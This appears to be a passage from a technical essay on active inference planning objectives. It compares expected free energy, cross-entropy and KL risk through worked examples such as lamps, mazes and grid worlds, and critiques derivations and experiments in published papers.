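Information gain appears with a minus sign, so more of it lowers the score if the first term stays the same, but the first term usually changes too. For the random lamp, the prediction matches p* in each state, so both terms are zero. For the informative lamp, the colour is certain in each state, so the first term is ln 2 and cancels the information gain. The first term equals cross-entropy minus ambiguity, so more noise lowers it when cross-entropy is fixed.

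The paper explains the information term by splitting entropy, but it drops a minus sign at the start of the derivation. Its printed result therefore makes entropy equal to minus ambiguity minus information gain, when it should be their sum. The paper acknowledges that maximising the entropy of observations also maximises ambiguity, which it calls likelihood entropy, but its conclusion mentions only the information.

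The paper also claims that an evidence objective effectively requires minimising information gain. The lamps are a counterexample, since cross-entropy is ln 2 for all of them and so neither rewards nor penalises information gain.

A further slip concerns expected free energy as a bound on KL risk. Millidge and colleagues correctly derive

KL(q‖p*) = G + I(o;s) − H(o)

but conclude that G is an upper bound only when information gain exceeds the entropy of the observations. The inequality should be the other way round. For discrete observations, information gain can never exceed that entropy, so G is always an upper bound when inference is exact. The gap between them is the ambiguity.

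Kuhn finds the same difference when deriving active inference from bounded rationality. With hidden states, the derived objective is expected free energy minus ambiguity. Kuhn interprets the difference as an incentive to keep options open, but in the courier example it is an incentive to watch the random lamp.

### Free information and Good's theorem

An agent can seek information without valuing it for its own sake, because information can improve later choices. Suppose the courier cares only about finding the parcel and may open one locker after looking at a lamp. The courier finds the parcel half the time without useful information and every time after seeing the informative lamp, so maximising expected utility is enough to make the courier look at that lamp.

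I. J. Good published a general proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, summarises Good's proof as showing that a coherent agent in Savage's decision theory always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Frank Ramsey had anticipated the argument in an unpublished note, and Torsell identifies a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson as another forerunner.

Suppose an agent can choose an act now or first learn the result e of a free experiment. Let u(b, s) be the utility of act b in state s. The best act available now has expected utility

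V(now) = max over b of Σ q(s) u(b, s)

If the agent learns e first, it can choose a different act for each result:

V(learn) = Σ q(e) [max over b of Σ q(s|e) u(b, s)]

Let b* be the best act now. An agent that learned e and took b* regardless would get V(now) on average, because averaging q(s|e) over the results gives q(s). For each result, the best act is at least as good as b*, so V(learn) is at least V(now). V(learn) is higher if some result with positive probability makes another act better than b*.

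The theorem assumes that the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then chooses the best act. It also assumes that the experiment leaves the available acts and their consequences unchanged. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" because gaining information can change them. For example, a poker player may do worse after glimpsing an opponent's cards if the opponent notices, and learning the ending of a detective novel can spoil the book.

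Within these limits, the theorem applies to cross-entropy planning, with u = ln p*. Let p* assign probability 0.9 to finding the parcel and 0.1 to not finding it. The score no longer includes the lamps' colours, and the courier opens whichever locker is more likely to hold the parcel, given what the lamp shows. Suppose another lamp reveals whether the parcel is brown or white, where the two colours are equally likely and independent of the parcel's location.

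| What the lamp reveals | Information gain | Chance of finding the parcel | Cross-entropy | KL risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.51 |
| The parcel's colour | 0.69 | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.51 |
| Its location, 90% reliably | 0.37 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Its location, with certainty | 0.69 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Cross-entropy falls only when information helps the courier find the parcel. Information gain is as high for the parcel's colour as for its location, so an information bonus alone does not distinguish useful facts from useless ones.

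KL risk is lower with the 90 per cent reliable lamp than with the perfect one, because a courier who follows the less reliable lamp succeeds exactly as often as p* specifies. With the perfect lamp, the courier could reduce KL risk to zero only by deliberately opening the wrong locker one time in ten.

A risk-minimising planner may also refuse free information if it recalculates its score after learning something. Suppose the parent with one concert ticket has had someone else toss the coin and seal the winner's name in an envelope. The KL risk is zero while the envelope is closed and 0.69 once the parent opens it, whichever name is inside. In general, if learning e doesn't change what the agent does,

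average KL risk after learning e = KL risk before + I(o;e)

Here I(o;e) is the information that e gives about the outcome. Early news about an outcome therefore counts against the plan, although an observation that reveals a hidden state lowers expected free energy. Average cross-entropy stays the same when the agent learns something but doesn't act on it.

### The cue in the maze

In *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility*, Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues (2021) simulated a mouse in a maze to argue that expected-utility maximisers fail to seek useful information. The maze has the same layout and cue as the one in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, and the cheese is equally likely to be in either upper arm. The mouse starts at the centre, has two moves and cannot leave an upper arm after entering it. The log-preferences are 6 for finding the cheese, −6 for a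 wrong arm and 0 for everything else. The outcome in an upper arm matches the cheese's location 98 per cent of the time.

The mouse that minimised expected free energy went to the cue and then to the cheese. The mouse that maximised expected utility was equally likely to visit the cue or wait at the centre. According to Sajid and colleagues, this was because it placed no value on the information.

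The indifference comes from the list of plans. Each mouse compared ten fixed sequences of moves, such as visiting the cue and then going left. No fixed sequence can find the cheese more than half the time, so all ten have an expected utility of zero. The list doesn't include visiting the cue and then going wherever it points, which has an expected utility of

0.98 × 6 − 0.02 × 6 = 5.76

When the expected-utility mouse happened to visit the cue, it used what it observed, because it chose again after each observation. But it could not take that later choice into account when it made its first move.

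Kuhn makes the argument by treating each whole strategy as a lottery. With utility 1 for the reward and −1 for the wrong arm, choosing an arm without the cue has an expected utility of zero, while fetching the cue first guarantees 1. An expected-utility maximiser that can react to the cue will therefore fetch it, even if its utility is proportional to reward.

In a variant where the mouse can leave a wrong arm, it can be genuinely indifferent between guessing and visiting the cue first. A mouse that guesses right collects two rewards, for a total of 2. One that guesses wrong loses 1 and then gains 1, for a total of 0. Visiting the cue first always gives a total of 1. Both strategies average 1 because a guess also reveals where the reward is. If utility is the square root of the total, guessing has an expected utility of 0.71 and visiting the cue first has a utility of 1, so a risk-averse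 mouse visits the cue first.

An information bonus can make up for not planning a reaction to the cue, but not reliably. In the original maze, the cue provides 0.69 nats of information and an upper arm provides 0.60, so the cue's advantage in expected free energy on the first move is only 0.10 nats. If the floor by the cue is wet, so that standing there has a log-preference of −0.5, a mouse that compares fixed sequences by expected free energy does better by entering an upper arm at once. An expected-utility mouse that can plan its reaction still goes to the cue first, with an expected utility of 5.26.

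Other planning shortcuts can make an agent overlook information. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) proves a version of Good's result for partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), the standard model of sequential decisions with hidden states. It then considers approximate methods that treat the hidden state as visible. These methods skip informative actions that bring no direct reward or access to better states. The loss is at least the value of the information minus the reward given up to get it. This loss comes from the approximation, since the goal is still to maximise expected reward.

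*Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) bounds the reward that an agent loses by planning without anticipating how it will react to future observations. The bound increases with the information that observations carry, and it is lower if the agent adds information gain to its reward. This supports treating the added information gain as a partial substitute for planning ahead. However, one step of the proof replaces √(2I) with I, where I is the information gain. This is valid only when I is at least 2 nats, and a yes-or-no signal carries at most 0.69 nats.

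The bonus has a clearer use when an agent looks only one step ahead. Suppose opening the right locker is worth 1, opening the wrong one −1 and looking at the informative lamp −0.1. The courier compares 0 for opening a locker with −0.1 for looking, and so opens a locker. If the courier also values information at w per nat, looking is better when

0.69w > 0.1

or w is above about 0.14. A courier who looks two steps ahead needs no bonus, because looking and then opening the right locker is worth 0.9. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) derives a threshold for this kind of choice. Every weight above the threshold gives the same, higher expected reward in that problem, so the exact weight doesn't matter there.

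### Which objectives are special cases?

Sajid and colleagues also present expected utility and optimal Bayesian design as special cases of expected free energy, and they derive each by removing part of the formula. Optimal Bayesian design is the practice of choosing the experiment expected to reveal the most.

Removing the preferences leaves only information gain. This corresponds to an agent with a uniform p*, since every plan then has the same cross-entropy. In the maze, such a mouse went to the cue and then stayed there or returned to the centre, because it would have learned nothing more by going to the cheese.

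Removing information gain from expected free energy leaves cross-entropy, and therefore expected utility, but in general no choice of preferences removes it. For expected free energy to rank plans by expected utility, information gain has to be equal for all plans or too small to affect the ranking, as it is when β is large enough for a fixed set of options. Optimal design is thus a special case of expected free energy in the ordinary sense, while getting expected utility generally requires deleting a term that would often change the choice.

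Conversely, expected free energy can be treated as a special case of expected utility if utility may depend on beliefs. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* treats information gain as an additional reward in a POMDP whose rewards can depend on the agent's beliefs as well as on states. The paper's recursive planning rule then selects the same actions as expected free energy at every point. The agent's utility therefore includes information gain as well as ln p* of what it observes.

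### Where the information term comes from

Active inference models perception as minimising variational free energy. When an agent observes o, it chooses beliefs q(s|o) to minimise

F = Σ q(s|o) [ln q(s|o) − ln p(o, s)]

Here p(o, s) is the agent's model of the world. F is at least −ln p(o), the surprise of the observation, and equals it when the beliefs follow Bayes' rule exactly. Expected free energy looks like the same quantity averaged over future observations, which would make information-seeking follow from the same principle as perception.

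Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, show that it is not. They define the "free energy of the future" by averaging F over predicted observations and replacing the model with one biased towards the agent's goals, p*(o, s). Leaving a out of the notation, the two quantities are

Free energy of the future = E[ln q(s|o) − ln p*(o, s)]

Expected free energy = E[ln q(s) − ln p*(o, s)]

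where E is the average over predicted states and observations. Expected free energy uses beliefs from before the observation where the other formula uses beliefs from after it. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the average of ln q(s|o) − ln q(s), which is information gain. Expected free energy is therefore the free energy of the future minus information gain, so the information term is there by construction.

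The paper also argues that the free energy of the future discourages exploration, because one way of writing it includes information gain as a penalty. But with exact inference and the biased model p*(o, s) = p*(o) q(s|o), the free energy of the future equals cross-entropy. The penalty cancels against the other term, and all three lamps score ln 2. This objective, the natural extension of perception into the future, therefore neither rewards nor penalizes information that the agent cannot use.

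Millidge and colleagues propose a replacement, the "free energy of the expected future", which is the KL divergence between the predicted and biased distributions over both states and observations. Its main attraction is that it reduces to variational free energy once the observation is known, so one objective can govern both perception and planning. They also say it must produce the same information-seeking as expected free energy, because both contain the same information term.

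But the new objective also subtracts ambiguity, and with exact inference it equals KL risk. A courier who minimises it is indifferent between the random and informative lamps, whereas one who minimises expected free energy prefers the informative lamp. The paper describes the additional pull towards unpredictable observations as another form of exploration, although the courier learns nothing from watching the random lamp.

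### Preferences over states and over observations

The formula for expected free energy needs a joint distribution p*(o, s), but a preference distribution usually covers only observations or only states. The two natural ways to extend it to a joint distribution can produce different scores.

If the preferences are over observations, one can extend them to a joint distribution using the agent's beliefs about the state given each observation, p*(o, s) = p*(o) q(s|o). Expected free energy is then cross-entropy minus information gain, or equivalently KL risk over observations plus ambiguity. If the preferences are over states, one can extend them using the agent's model of how states produce observations, p*(o, s) = p*(s) q(o|s). Expected free energy is then KL risk over states plus ambiguity.

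Champion, Bowman and colleagues, in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, call the task of deriving all the common formulas from one definition the "unification problem". They consider the three formulas just described and a fourth that combines the entropy of states with an expected energy. The two formulas based on observations are equal, and so are the two based on states if the preference distribution uses the agent's own q(o|s). Under that condition, the state-based score is never lower than the observation-based score.

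That condition restricts which preferences over observations an agent can have. Suppose there are two states and two observations, and each state produces its corresponding observation with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4. However the agent distributes probability over the states, the probability of the first observation must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. A preference of 0.8 for that observation therefore has no matching preference over states, because the two states would need probabilities of 2 and −1.

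The restriction disappears if each state produces its own distinct observation with certainty. It doesn't prevent designers from building a working agent. Champion and colleagues point out that a designer can specify preferences over states or over observations and use the corresponding formula. Problems arise when the designer needs both, or assumes that a result about one formula applies to the other.

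If the preference distribution shares both the agent's q(o|s) and its q(s|o), and at least one observation is possible in every state, Bayes' rule forces the preferred distribution over states to equal the predicted one, so the agent can prefer only what it already expects. Champion and colleagues find this problem in some older presentations of active inference but not in more recent ones.

They also state that minimising the state-based score will minimise the observation-based score, because the state-based score is an upper bound on the other. An upper bound doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a hotel room can be warm from a radiator, warm from a stove, or cold, and the guest can feel only whether it is warm. The preference distribution over these states is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), which gives warmth a probability of 0.9. One plan always uses the radiator. Another uses the radiator with probability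 0.35, uses the stove with probability 0.35, and leaves the room cold with probability 0.3. Ambiguity is zero for both plans, because each state always produces the same observation.

| Plan | Expected free energy from observations | Expected free energy from states |
|---|---|---|
| Always the radiator | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Radiator, stove or cold | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The observation-based score favours the radiator, while the state-based score favours the plan that leaves the guest cold 30 per cent of the time. The state-based score rewards uncertainty about the source of heat, which the guest neither feels nor cares about. Cross-entropy favours the radiator under both descriptions.

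Champion and colleagues conclude that neither definition is fully satisfactory. The state-based definition has a published derivation, which assumes that the agent will reach its preferred distribution over states, but it doesn't yield the observation-based formulas. The observation-based definition connects all four formulas, with an inequality between the two pairs, but had no derivation from first principles.

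## Planning over several steps: derivations and measured results

Someone likes two rooms equally and has to choose which one to work in for each of the next ten hours. Their preference distribution for every hour is p* = (0.5, 0.5). Every plan has a cross-entropy of ln 2 nats per hour, or 6.93 nats over the ten hours. The plans' KL risks differ, and also depend on whether the planner scores each hour separately or all ten together.

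### Cross-entropy adds up over time and KL risk does not

Let Q be the predicted distribution over whole sequences of observations, P* the preference distribution over whole sequences, and qₜ the prediction for step t alone. If p* applies at every step, P* gives each sequence the product of the preferred probabilities of its observations, and the cross-entropies add up, as in Levine's utility for trajectories:

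H(Q, P*) = Σ H(qₜ, p*)

This holds even if the steps depend on one another, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

Entropies add up only if the steps are independent. If early observations help to predict later ones, the entropy of the sequence, H(Q), is lower than the total of the separate entropies. Subtracting entropy from cross-entropy therefore gives

KL(Q‖P*) = Σ KL(qₜ‖p*) + [Σ H(qₜ) − H(Q)]

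The bracket is zero for independent steps and positive otherwise.

| Plan | Cross-entropy | KL risk, added hour by hour | KL risk of the whole day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the larger room | 6.93 | 6.93 | 6.93 |
| Toss a coin once, then stay put | 6.93 | 0 | 6.24 |
| Draw a room every hour, the larger with probability 0.8 | 6.93 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| Toss a coin every hour | 6.93 | 0 | 0 |

With a single toss, each room has an even chance at any given hour, so every hour's KL risk is zero. But only two sequences can occur, each with probability 1/2, while P* is uniform over 1,024 sequences. The KL risk of the whole day is therefore 10 ln 2 − ln 2 = 9 ln 2, or 6.24 nats. The single toss has a lower KL risk than the 80/20 draw when the risk is added hour by hour, but a higher one when it is measured over the whole day.

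Adding up KL risk hour by hour can also make an agent want to toss again, like the parent with the concert ticket. Before the toss, the plan to toss once and stay put scores zero, but after the first hour, staying put for the other nine scores 9 ln 2. The whole-day score already includes this 9 ln 2, because it equals the KL risk of the first hour (0) plus the average KL risk of the remaining nine once the agent knows where it is (9 ln 2).

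Published work uses both versions. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* adds up KL risk step by step, whereas *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) defines it over the whole sequence of states.

### Planning that assumes good luck

Many planning methods assume a good outcome and infer what the agent probably did. But a good outcome is evidence of luck as well as of good choices. If a gambler went home rich, we can infer that the gambler won, but that doesn't make gambling a good plan. Researchers call this error optimistic inference.

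Let P(o|a) be the probability that the agent's model gives to outcome o after action a. Suppose that planning can replace it with a more favourable belief, b(o|a), at a cost of KL(b‖P). The value of the action is then the highest value, over all beliefs b, of

Σ b(o|a) u(o) − KL(b‖P)

This maximum is ln E[exp(u)], where E is the average under P. It is the formula for a risk-seeking agent with exponential utility and β = 1.

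Suppose the choice is between 1 unit of utility for certain and a gamble with equal chances of 3 and −3. For the gamble, the best b gives winning a probability of 0.9975. The expected utility is then 2.99, and subtracting the distortion penalty of 0.68 leaves 2.31. The certain option is still worth 1, because its outcome doesn't depend on chance.

| Value of an action (higher is better) | Gamble on 3 or −3 | 1 for certain |
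|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0 | 1 |
| Expected utility plus entropy, as in KL risk with β = 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| ln E[exp(u)] | 2.31 | 1 |

Optimism is a different fault from the entropy bonus in KL risk. With two possible outcomes, the entropy bonus is at most ln 2, but the optimism bonus grows with the stakes. The optimistic formula gives a gamble on 30 or −30 a value of 29.3.

The exponential causes the error. In Shachter and Peot's older method, the probability of success rises linearly with value. If −3 is rescaled to 0 and 3 to 1, the gamble has a success probability of 0.5 and the certain option 0.67, so inferring the decision from success correctly selects the certain option. If the probability of success is proportional to exp(u) instead, the gamble is 3.7 times as likely to succeed as the certain option.

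### Cancelling the entropy of actions

In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) compare several kinds of inference used for planning. They show that all of them optimise the same expression except for an entropy term, and identify which entropy term corresponds to choosing the best policy.

Consider a single decision in which π(a) is the probability of choosing action a and all actions start with equal prior probability. Ordinary inference, known as marginal inference, minimises the following, apart from a constant:

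Σ π(a) [ln π(a) + KL(b‖P) − Σ b(o|a) u(o)]

The average of ln π(a) is minus the entropy of the choice, so marginal inference rewards the agent for choosing at random. Adding that entropy back cancels the reward. Over several steps, the correction is

Σ H(aₜ|sₜ₋₁)

where H(aₜ|sₜ₋₁) is the entropy of each action given the state in which the agent takes it.

The correction matters because marginal inference treats the agent's own later actions partly as chance events. Suppose one door leads to a guaranteed utility of 2, and another leads to a room with four buttons, one of which gives 3 while the others give 0. An agent that knows which button gives 3 should choose the room. Marginal inference averages exp(u) over the four buttons, which gives the room a value of ln [(e³ + 3)/4] ≈ 1.75, less than the guaranteed 2. The correction raises the room's value to 3, so the agent chooses it.

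The correction does not stop the planner from distorting its beliefs about chance. Both changes are necessary in the choice between the gamble on 3 or −3 and the certain 1:

| | Planning can alter beliefs about chance | Beliefs about chance stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal inference | Gambles 79% of the time | Gambles 27% of the time |
| Action entropy cancelled | Always gambles | Always takes the certain 1 |

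Cancelling only the action entropy makes the problem worse here, because the agent then acts on its optimism every time. If b must equal P, the objective becomes expected utility again, because the KL penalty is zero and only the average of u remains.

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues recover expected utility in a different way. They let the planner distort its beliefs but include an inverse temperature, so that the value of a policy is

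(1/β) ln E[exp(βu)]

They treat β as an adjustable appetite for risk and prove that, as β approaches zero, planning becomes the standard linear program for maximising expected reward. In the example, the gamble is worth 1.71 at β = 0.5 and 0.44 at β = 0.1. The planner takes the certain reward of 1 only when β is below about 0.24.

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries describe the correction as essentially turning inference into maximising expected reward. This is accurate when β is close to zero, when beliefs about chance stay fixed, or when outcomes don't depend on chance, but not in general. If the predictions are given, the ranking of actions under cross-entropy doesn't depend on β, but an optimistic planner's predictions change with β.

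Two other kinds of inference in the comparison also have weaknesses. The first looks for the single most probable successful history, so it assumes that every chance event turns out favorably. This gives the gamble a value of 3 + ln 0.5, also 2.31. The second looks for the best fixed sequence of actions, so it cannot adapt to events. Finding that sequence is also computationally harder in general than finding the best policy, even though a policy specifies an action for every state. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues conclude that the earlier kinds of inference suit only environments with little randomness.

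### One table for four objectives

Nuijten and colleagues, whose version of risk-minimising planning does not reward random actions, extend this approach to expected free energy. Their table lists the entropy terms that turn marginal inference into each of the other objectives. In the version below, s is the agent's state, o is an observation and θ is the unknown layout of the environment. All the objectives are minimised, so terms with a plus sign are penalties and terms with a minus sign are rewards.

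| Objective | Entropy terms at each step |
|---|---|
| Marginal inference | None |
| Cross-entropy planning | + H(aₜ\|sₜ₋₁) |
| Risk-minimising planning | + H(aₜ\|sₜ₋₁) − H(sₜ\|sₜ₋₁, aₜ) |
| Planning by expected free energy | + H(aₜ\|sₜ₋₁) − H(sₜ\|sₜ₋₁, aₜ) + 2H(oₜ\|sₜ, θ) − H(oₜ\|sₜ) |

In a deterministic environment, the entropy of the next state is zero, so risk-minimising and cross-entropy planning coincide. A planner also cannot be optimistic about luck, because each action has only one possible outcome.

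The two observation terms in the last row combine a penalty and a reward. The penalty is one copy of H(oₜ|sₜ, θ), which is the ambiguity when the layout is counted among the hidden facts. The reward comes from the remainder, H(oₜ|sₜ, θ) − H(oₜ|sₜ), which is minus the information that the observation gives about the layout.

An earlier table in *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (Nuijten and Lukashchuk, 2025) had no reward for learning about the layout, and its entry for active inference left out the correction for action entropy. The table also listed a planner that rewards an unpredictable next state under the name "maximum ambiguity" planning, which is more direct than "risk minimisation".

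The signs also affect how hard the objectives are to optimise. Cross-entropy planning adds only a penalty, so finding a plan is a plain minimisation. The objectives in the last two rows contain both penalties and rewards for entropy, so the algorithm has to minimise over some quantities and maximise over others. Nuijten and colleagues had to slow the algorithm's updates to keep it stable, and they have no proof that it always converges.

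### Three grid worlds with an unknown layout

Nuijten and colleagues tested the objectives in three small worlds, running each method for 1,000 episodes in each world.

In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a 4×4 grid of ice with two hidden holes and slips in the wrong direction on 10 per cent of moves. Its sensors report whether each square is safe but are less reliable for distant squares. A scan takes one time step and makes the sensors almost perfect for the rest of the episode.

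RockSample also uses a 4×4 grid, but the agent's moves never slip. Each of three rocks is equally likely to be good or bad. Taking a good rock earns 2, taking a bad one loses 3, and leaving the grid earns 1. The agent can check a rock from anywhere, but the reading is certain only when the agent is standing on that rock. From two squares away, the reading is right 75 per cent of the time.

In Wumpus World, the agent looks for gold among four pits and a monster. A breeze or a stench indicates that a pit or the monster is on a neighbouring square, but not which square. The agent is unsure of its own position, and it slips on 1 per cent of moves. A scan makes these signals more precise for one step only.

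| Method | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, average reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal inference | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Cross-entropy planning | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Risk-minimising planning | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Earlier expected-free-energy method | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| Planning by expected free energy | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

The earlier method, from the same research group, penalises ambiguity but doesn't reward information about the layout. It does well in Frozen Lake because a scan there leads to a lasting state with clearer observations. In the other two worlds, a check or scan improves only one observation, so the method gives no incentive to use it.

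The cross-entropy planner in these tests is weaker than a full expected-utility maximiser, so these results don't show that cross-entropy planning in general cannot seek information. A planned action can depend only on the agent's state just before it, and in RockSample that state is just the agent's position. No plan can therefore include checking a rock and taking it only if the reading is good. The agent replans after each real reading, but it doesn't take that replanning into account when deciding whether to check.

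The payoffs in RockSample show how much this restriction costs. Taking an unchecked rock is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5 on average, so an agent that cannot plan to use a reading should go straight to the exit and earn 1. The first four methods in the table did exactly that, in three steps. An agent that can plan to stand on each rock, check it and take only the good ones expects

1 + 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 4

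Such an agent needs no bonus for information, because free information that improves a later choice already has value. Planning by expected free energy averaged 4.01 and collected 98.7 per cent of the good rocks. Its information bonus almost fully compensated for its inability to plan a reaction, but the experiment does not show that planning by expected free energy is better than maximising expected utility.

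The name "cross-entropy planning" is also slightly inaccurate in the two worlds where the agent slips, because the algorithm lets favourable outcomes alter the planner's beliefs about its movements. The planner can therefore still underestimate the danger of slipping.

Frozen Lake and Wumpus World allow a comparison between cross-entropy and KL risk because both planners have the same restrictions. In Frozen Lake, minimising risk did slightly worse than minimising cross-entropy, though the confidence intervals overlapped. In Wumpus World, minimising risk succeeded more than four times as often. Nuijten and colleagues attribute this to slipping, which gives the next state some entropy.

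Slipping cannot fully explain the difference, because it adds only about 0.07 nats of entropy per move in Wumpus World, compared with 0.44 in Frozen Lake, where the entropy term didn't help. In the two Wumpus World episodes that the paper illustrates, the cross-entropy planner stalled near the start, while the risk-minimising one wandered and failed to find the gold. Wandering will sometimes lead to the gold by accident, which may account for part of the difference. The algorithm may also account for some of it. In separate tests in Wumpus World, the risk-minimising algorithm converged in at most 40 per cent of runs, while the cross-entropy algorithm always did.

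### Plans and policies

A driver can take a short road that forks before a bridge, or a long road that is always open. One branch of the fork is blocked, equally likely to be either one, and the driver sees which at the fork. Getting through by the short road is worth 1, getting stuck is worth 0, and taking the long road is worth 0.7.

A planner that compares fixed sequences considers "short road, then left" and "short road, then right". Each is worth 0.5, so it chooses the long road. A planner that compares policies can also consider "short road, then whichever branch is open", which is worth 1. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) uses a similar example to distinguish open-loop planning, which fixes later actions in advance, from closed-loop planning, which lets them depend on what happens. Replanning at the fork doesn't help the open-loop planner,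 because it never reaches the fork.

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries tested the difference in three environments by comparing marginal inference, inference with the action-entropy correction, and their own method for expected free energy. Where possible, they also included two existing active-inference methods. One scores fixed action sequences by expected free energy. The other, Sophisticated Inference, searches a tree of possible future observations and chooses an action for each branch.

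Their T-shaped maze had a reward in one of two arms and a cue that revealed which. Across 200 episodes, all three methods based on expected free energy visited the cue every time and always found the reward. Marginal inference and corrected inference never visited the cue, and found the reward in 48 and 52 per cent of episodes, respectively. As in the mouse simulation by Sajid and colleagues, the methods without an information bonus couldn't make a planned action depend on what the cue would show.

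Because moves in this maze were deterministic, fixed sequences of moves did as well as policies. The "Reactivity Maze" adds randomness. It has five squares in a ring, and one of two of these squares holds the reward. Visiting the cue reveals which one, but the agent then returns to a random square, so the right move depends on where it lands. A parameter controls how reliably moves work, and when it is low, moves usually drop the agent into a safe pit that it cannot leave.

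With the knob at maximum, ending on the correct square of the ring gives a reward of 1, and ending on any other square of the ring gives −1. The safe pit gives 0.33.

| Method | Average reward | Correct square | Safe pit | Visited the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal inference | 0.33 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Corrected inference | 0.18 | 17% | 64% | 0% |
| Expected free energy of fixed sequences | 0.56 | 61% | 21% | 66% |
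| Sophisticated Inference | 0.96 | 94% | 6% | 100% |
| Expected free energy of policies | 1.00 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Comparing the third and fifth rows supports using policies. Both methods assign value to information, but the one that scores fixed sequences underestimates the cue's value because it doesn't account for adapting to what the cue reveals. It didn't visit the cue in about a third of episodes.

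Corrected inference did worse than marginal inference, which is strange if the correction produces expected-reward maximisation. Without the cue, guessing between the two possible reward squares is worth 0 on average and the safe pit is worth 0.33. A planner that maximises expected reward but cannot use the cue should always choose the pit, yet this one stayed out of it in 36 per cent of episodes. Remaining optimism may be the reason. With β = 1, the value of an even gamble between 1 and −1 is

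ln [(e + e⁻¹)/2] = 0.43

which is higher than 0.33. This doesn't explain why the planner gambled in only some episodes, so imperfect optimisation probably also played a part.

A full expected-reward maximiser would go to the cue without any bonus, because with the knob at maximum it could visit the cue, return to the ring and move to the correct square for a guaranteed reward of 1. The experiment made the cue slightly less attractive by lowering its prior probability by a factor of 1.2, but this penalty is only ln 1.2 = 0.18 nats.

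The follow-up by Nuijten and de Vries confirms that an information bonus isn't enough by itself. Agents with the bonus could not use information to succeed reliably when their later actions could not depend on later states. The paper also reports that methods without a bonus do not seek information, even when later actions can depend on both the agent's position and the hidden location of the reward.

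That second result has limited bearing on expected utility. A plan whose later actions depend directly on the reward's location, even if the agent has not visited the cue, assumes that the agent will know the location anyway, so the cue seems unnecessary. A full expected-utility planner would let later actions depend only on what the agent had observed.

The remaining environment, DoorKey, is a larger test of planning. The agent must find a key, unlock a door between two rooms and reach a goal, while seeing only the 3×3 area around it. The two existing active-inference methods couldn't run on it because they require a list of every state and observation. Marginal inference succeeded in 4 of 100 episodes, while corrected inference and the method with an information bonus each succeeded in 89.

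As in the room with four buttons, a planner that treats its later actions as partly random is at a disadvantage in this task, because only a few long action sequences lead to the goal. The information bonus didn't raise the success rate, because the agent sees the key and door as it explores. Episodes took 30.7 steps on average with the bonus and 27.3 without it.

### How KL risk can favour a plan that misses its goal

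The entropy term's effect is clearest on the nine-square grid in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*. Agents had four moves to reach the far corner, and only 6 of the 256 possible sequences succeed. The agents could see their position but had to learn where each move led.

Agents without intermediate targets came to rate some failing plans above the successful ones, and the paper traces this to KL risk. These agents had seldom tried the failing plans, so their predictions of where those plans led were spread out. A spread-out prediction has a lower KL divergence from a sharp preference distribution than a confident prediction of the wrong square does.

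A calculation with invented preferences shows how large the effect can be. "Hard" preferences give the target square 0.92 and every other square 0.01. "Soft" preferences fall by a factor of e with each square away from the target. One plan follows a known route along two edges to the far corner. The other is so unfamiliar that the agent considers all nine squares equally likely after every move. The scores are totals over the four moves.

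| Preferences | Cross-entropy: known route, unfamiliar plan | KL risk: known route, unfamiliar plan |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, final target only | 13.90, 16.41 | 13.90, 7.62 |
| Soft, final target only | 9.26, 11.26 | 9.26, 2.47 |
| Hard, a target for each step | 0.33, 16.41 | 0.33, 7.62 |
| Soft, a target for each step | 3.55, 10.88 | 3.55, 2.09 |

Cross-entropy favours the known route in every row. KL risk subtracts 4 ln 9 = 8.79 nats from the unfamiliar plan's score, which puts that plan ahead in every row except the one with hard targets for each step. When only the corner counts, even a perfect route scores badly on its first three moves because it passes through squares the agent is sure are not the goal.

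The experiment followed the same pattern. Only agents with hard targets for each step consistently gave a successful plan the best score, both for KL risk and for how well the plan explained their observations. With soft targets for each step, every plan's KL risk settled between 2 and 4, with no clear gap between successful and failed plans.

The paper suggests that softer preferences can limit the problem when agents have only a final target. Softer preferences don't remove the problem in the calculation above, where the unfamiliar plan wins by 6.3 nats with hard preferences and 6.8 with soft ones. Sharp enough preferences would remove it, but they would have to give each wrong square a probability below about one in 7 million.

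Despite these scores, the agents often reached the corner. At each step, they added up the probabilities of all the plans that recommended a given move and took the move with the highest total, rather than following the plan with the best score. Most of the time, enough plans recommended moving right or down to outweigh the mistaken ones. The agents also gave less weight to plans that explained their observations poorly, which counted against unfamiliar plans.

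These safeguards sometimes failed. Around the fiftieth attempt, wrong moves gained probability, and the success rate of agents without intermediate targets dropped sharply before recovering. Over the whole experiment, agents with soft preferences spent 15 per cent of their time steps in the goal corner, and those with hard preferences spent 14.2 per cent. The maximum was 20 per cent, because an agent could be there only on the last of its five steps, so the two groups succeeded on about 75 and 71 per cent of attempts.

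Agents without intermediate targets learned from their mistakes where more of the moves led and discovered all six successful routes, which could help if an obstacle blocked one of them. The paper therefore describes the low KL risk of unfamiliar plans as an implicit drive to explore, in addition to the explicit rewards for information in expected free energy.

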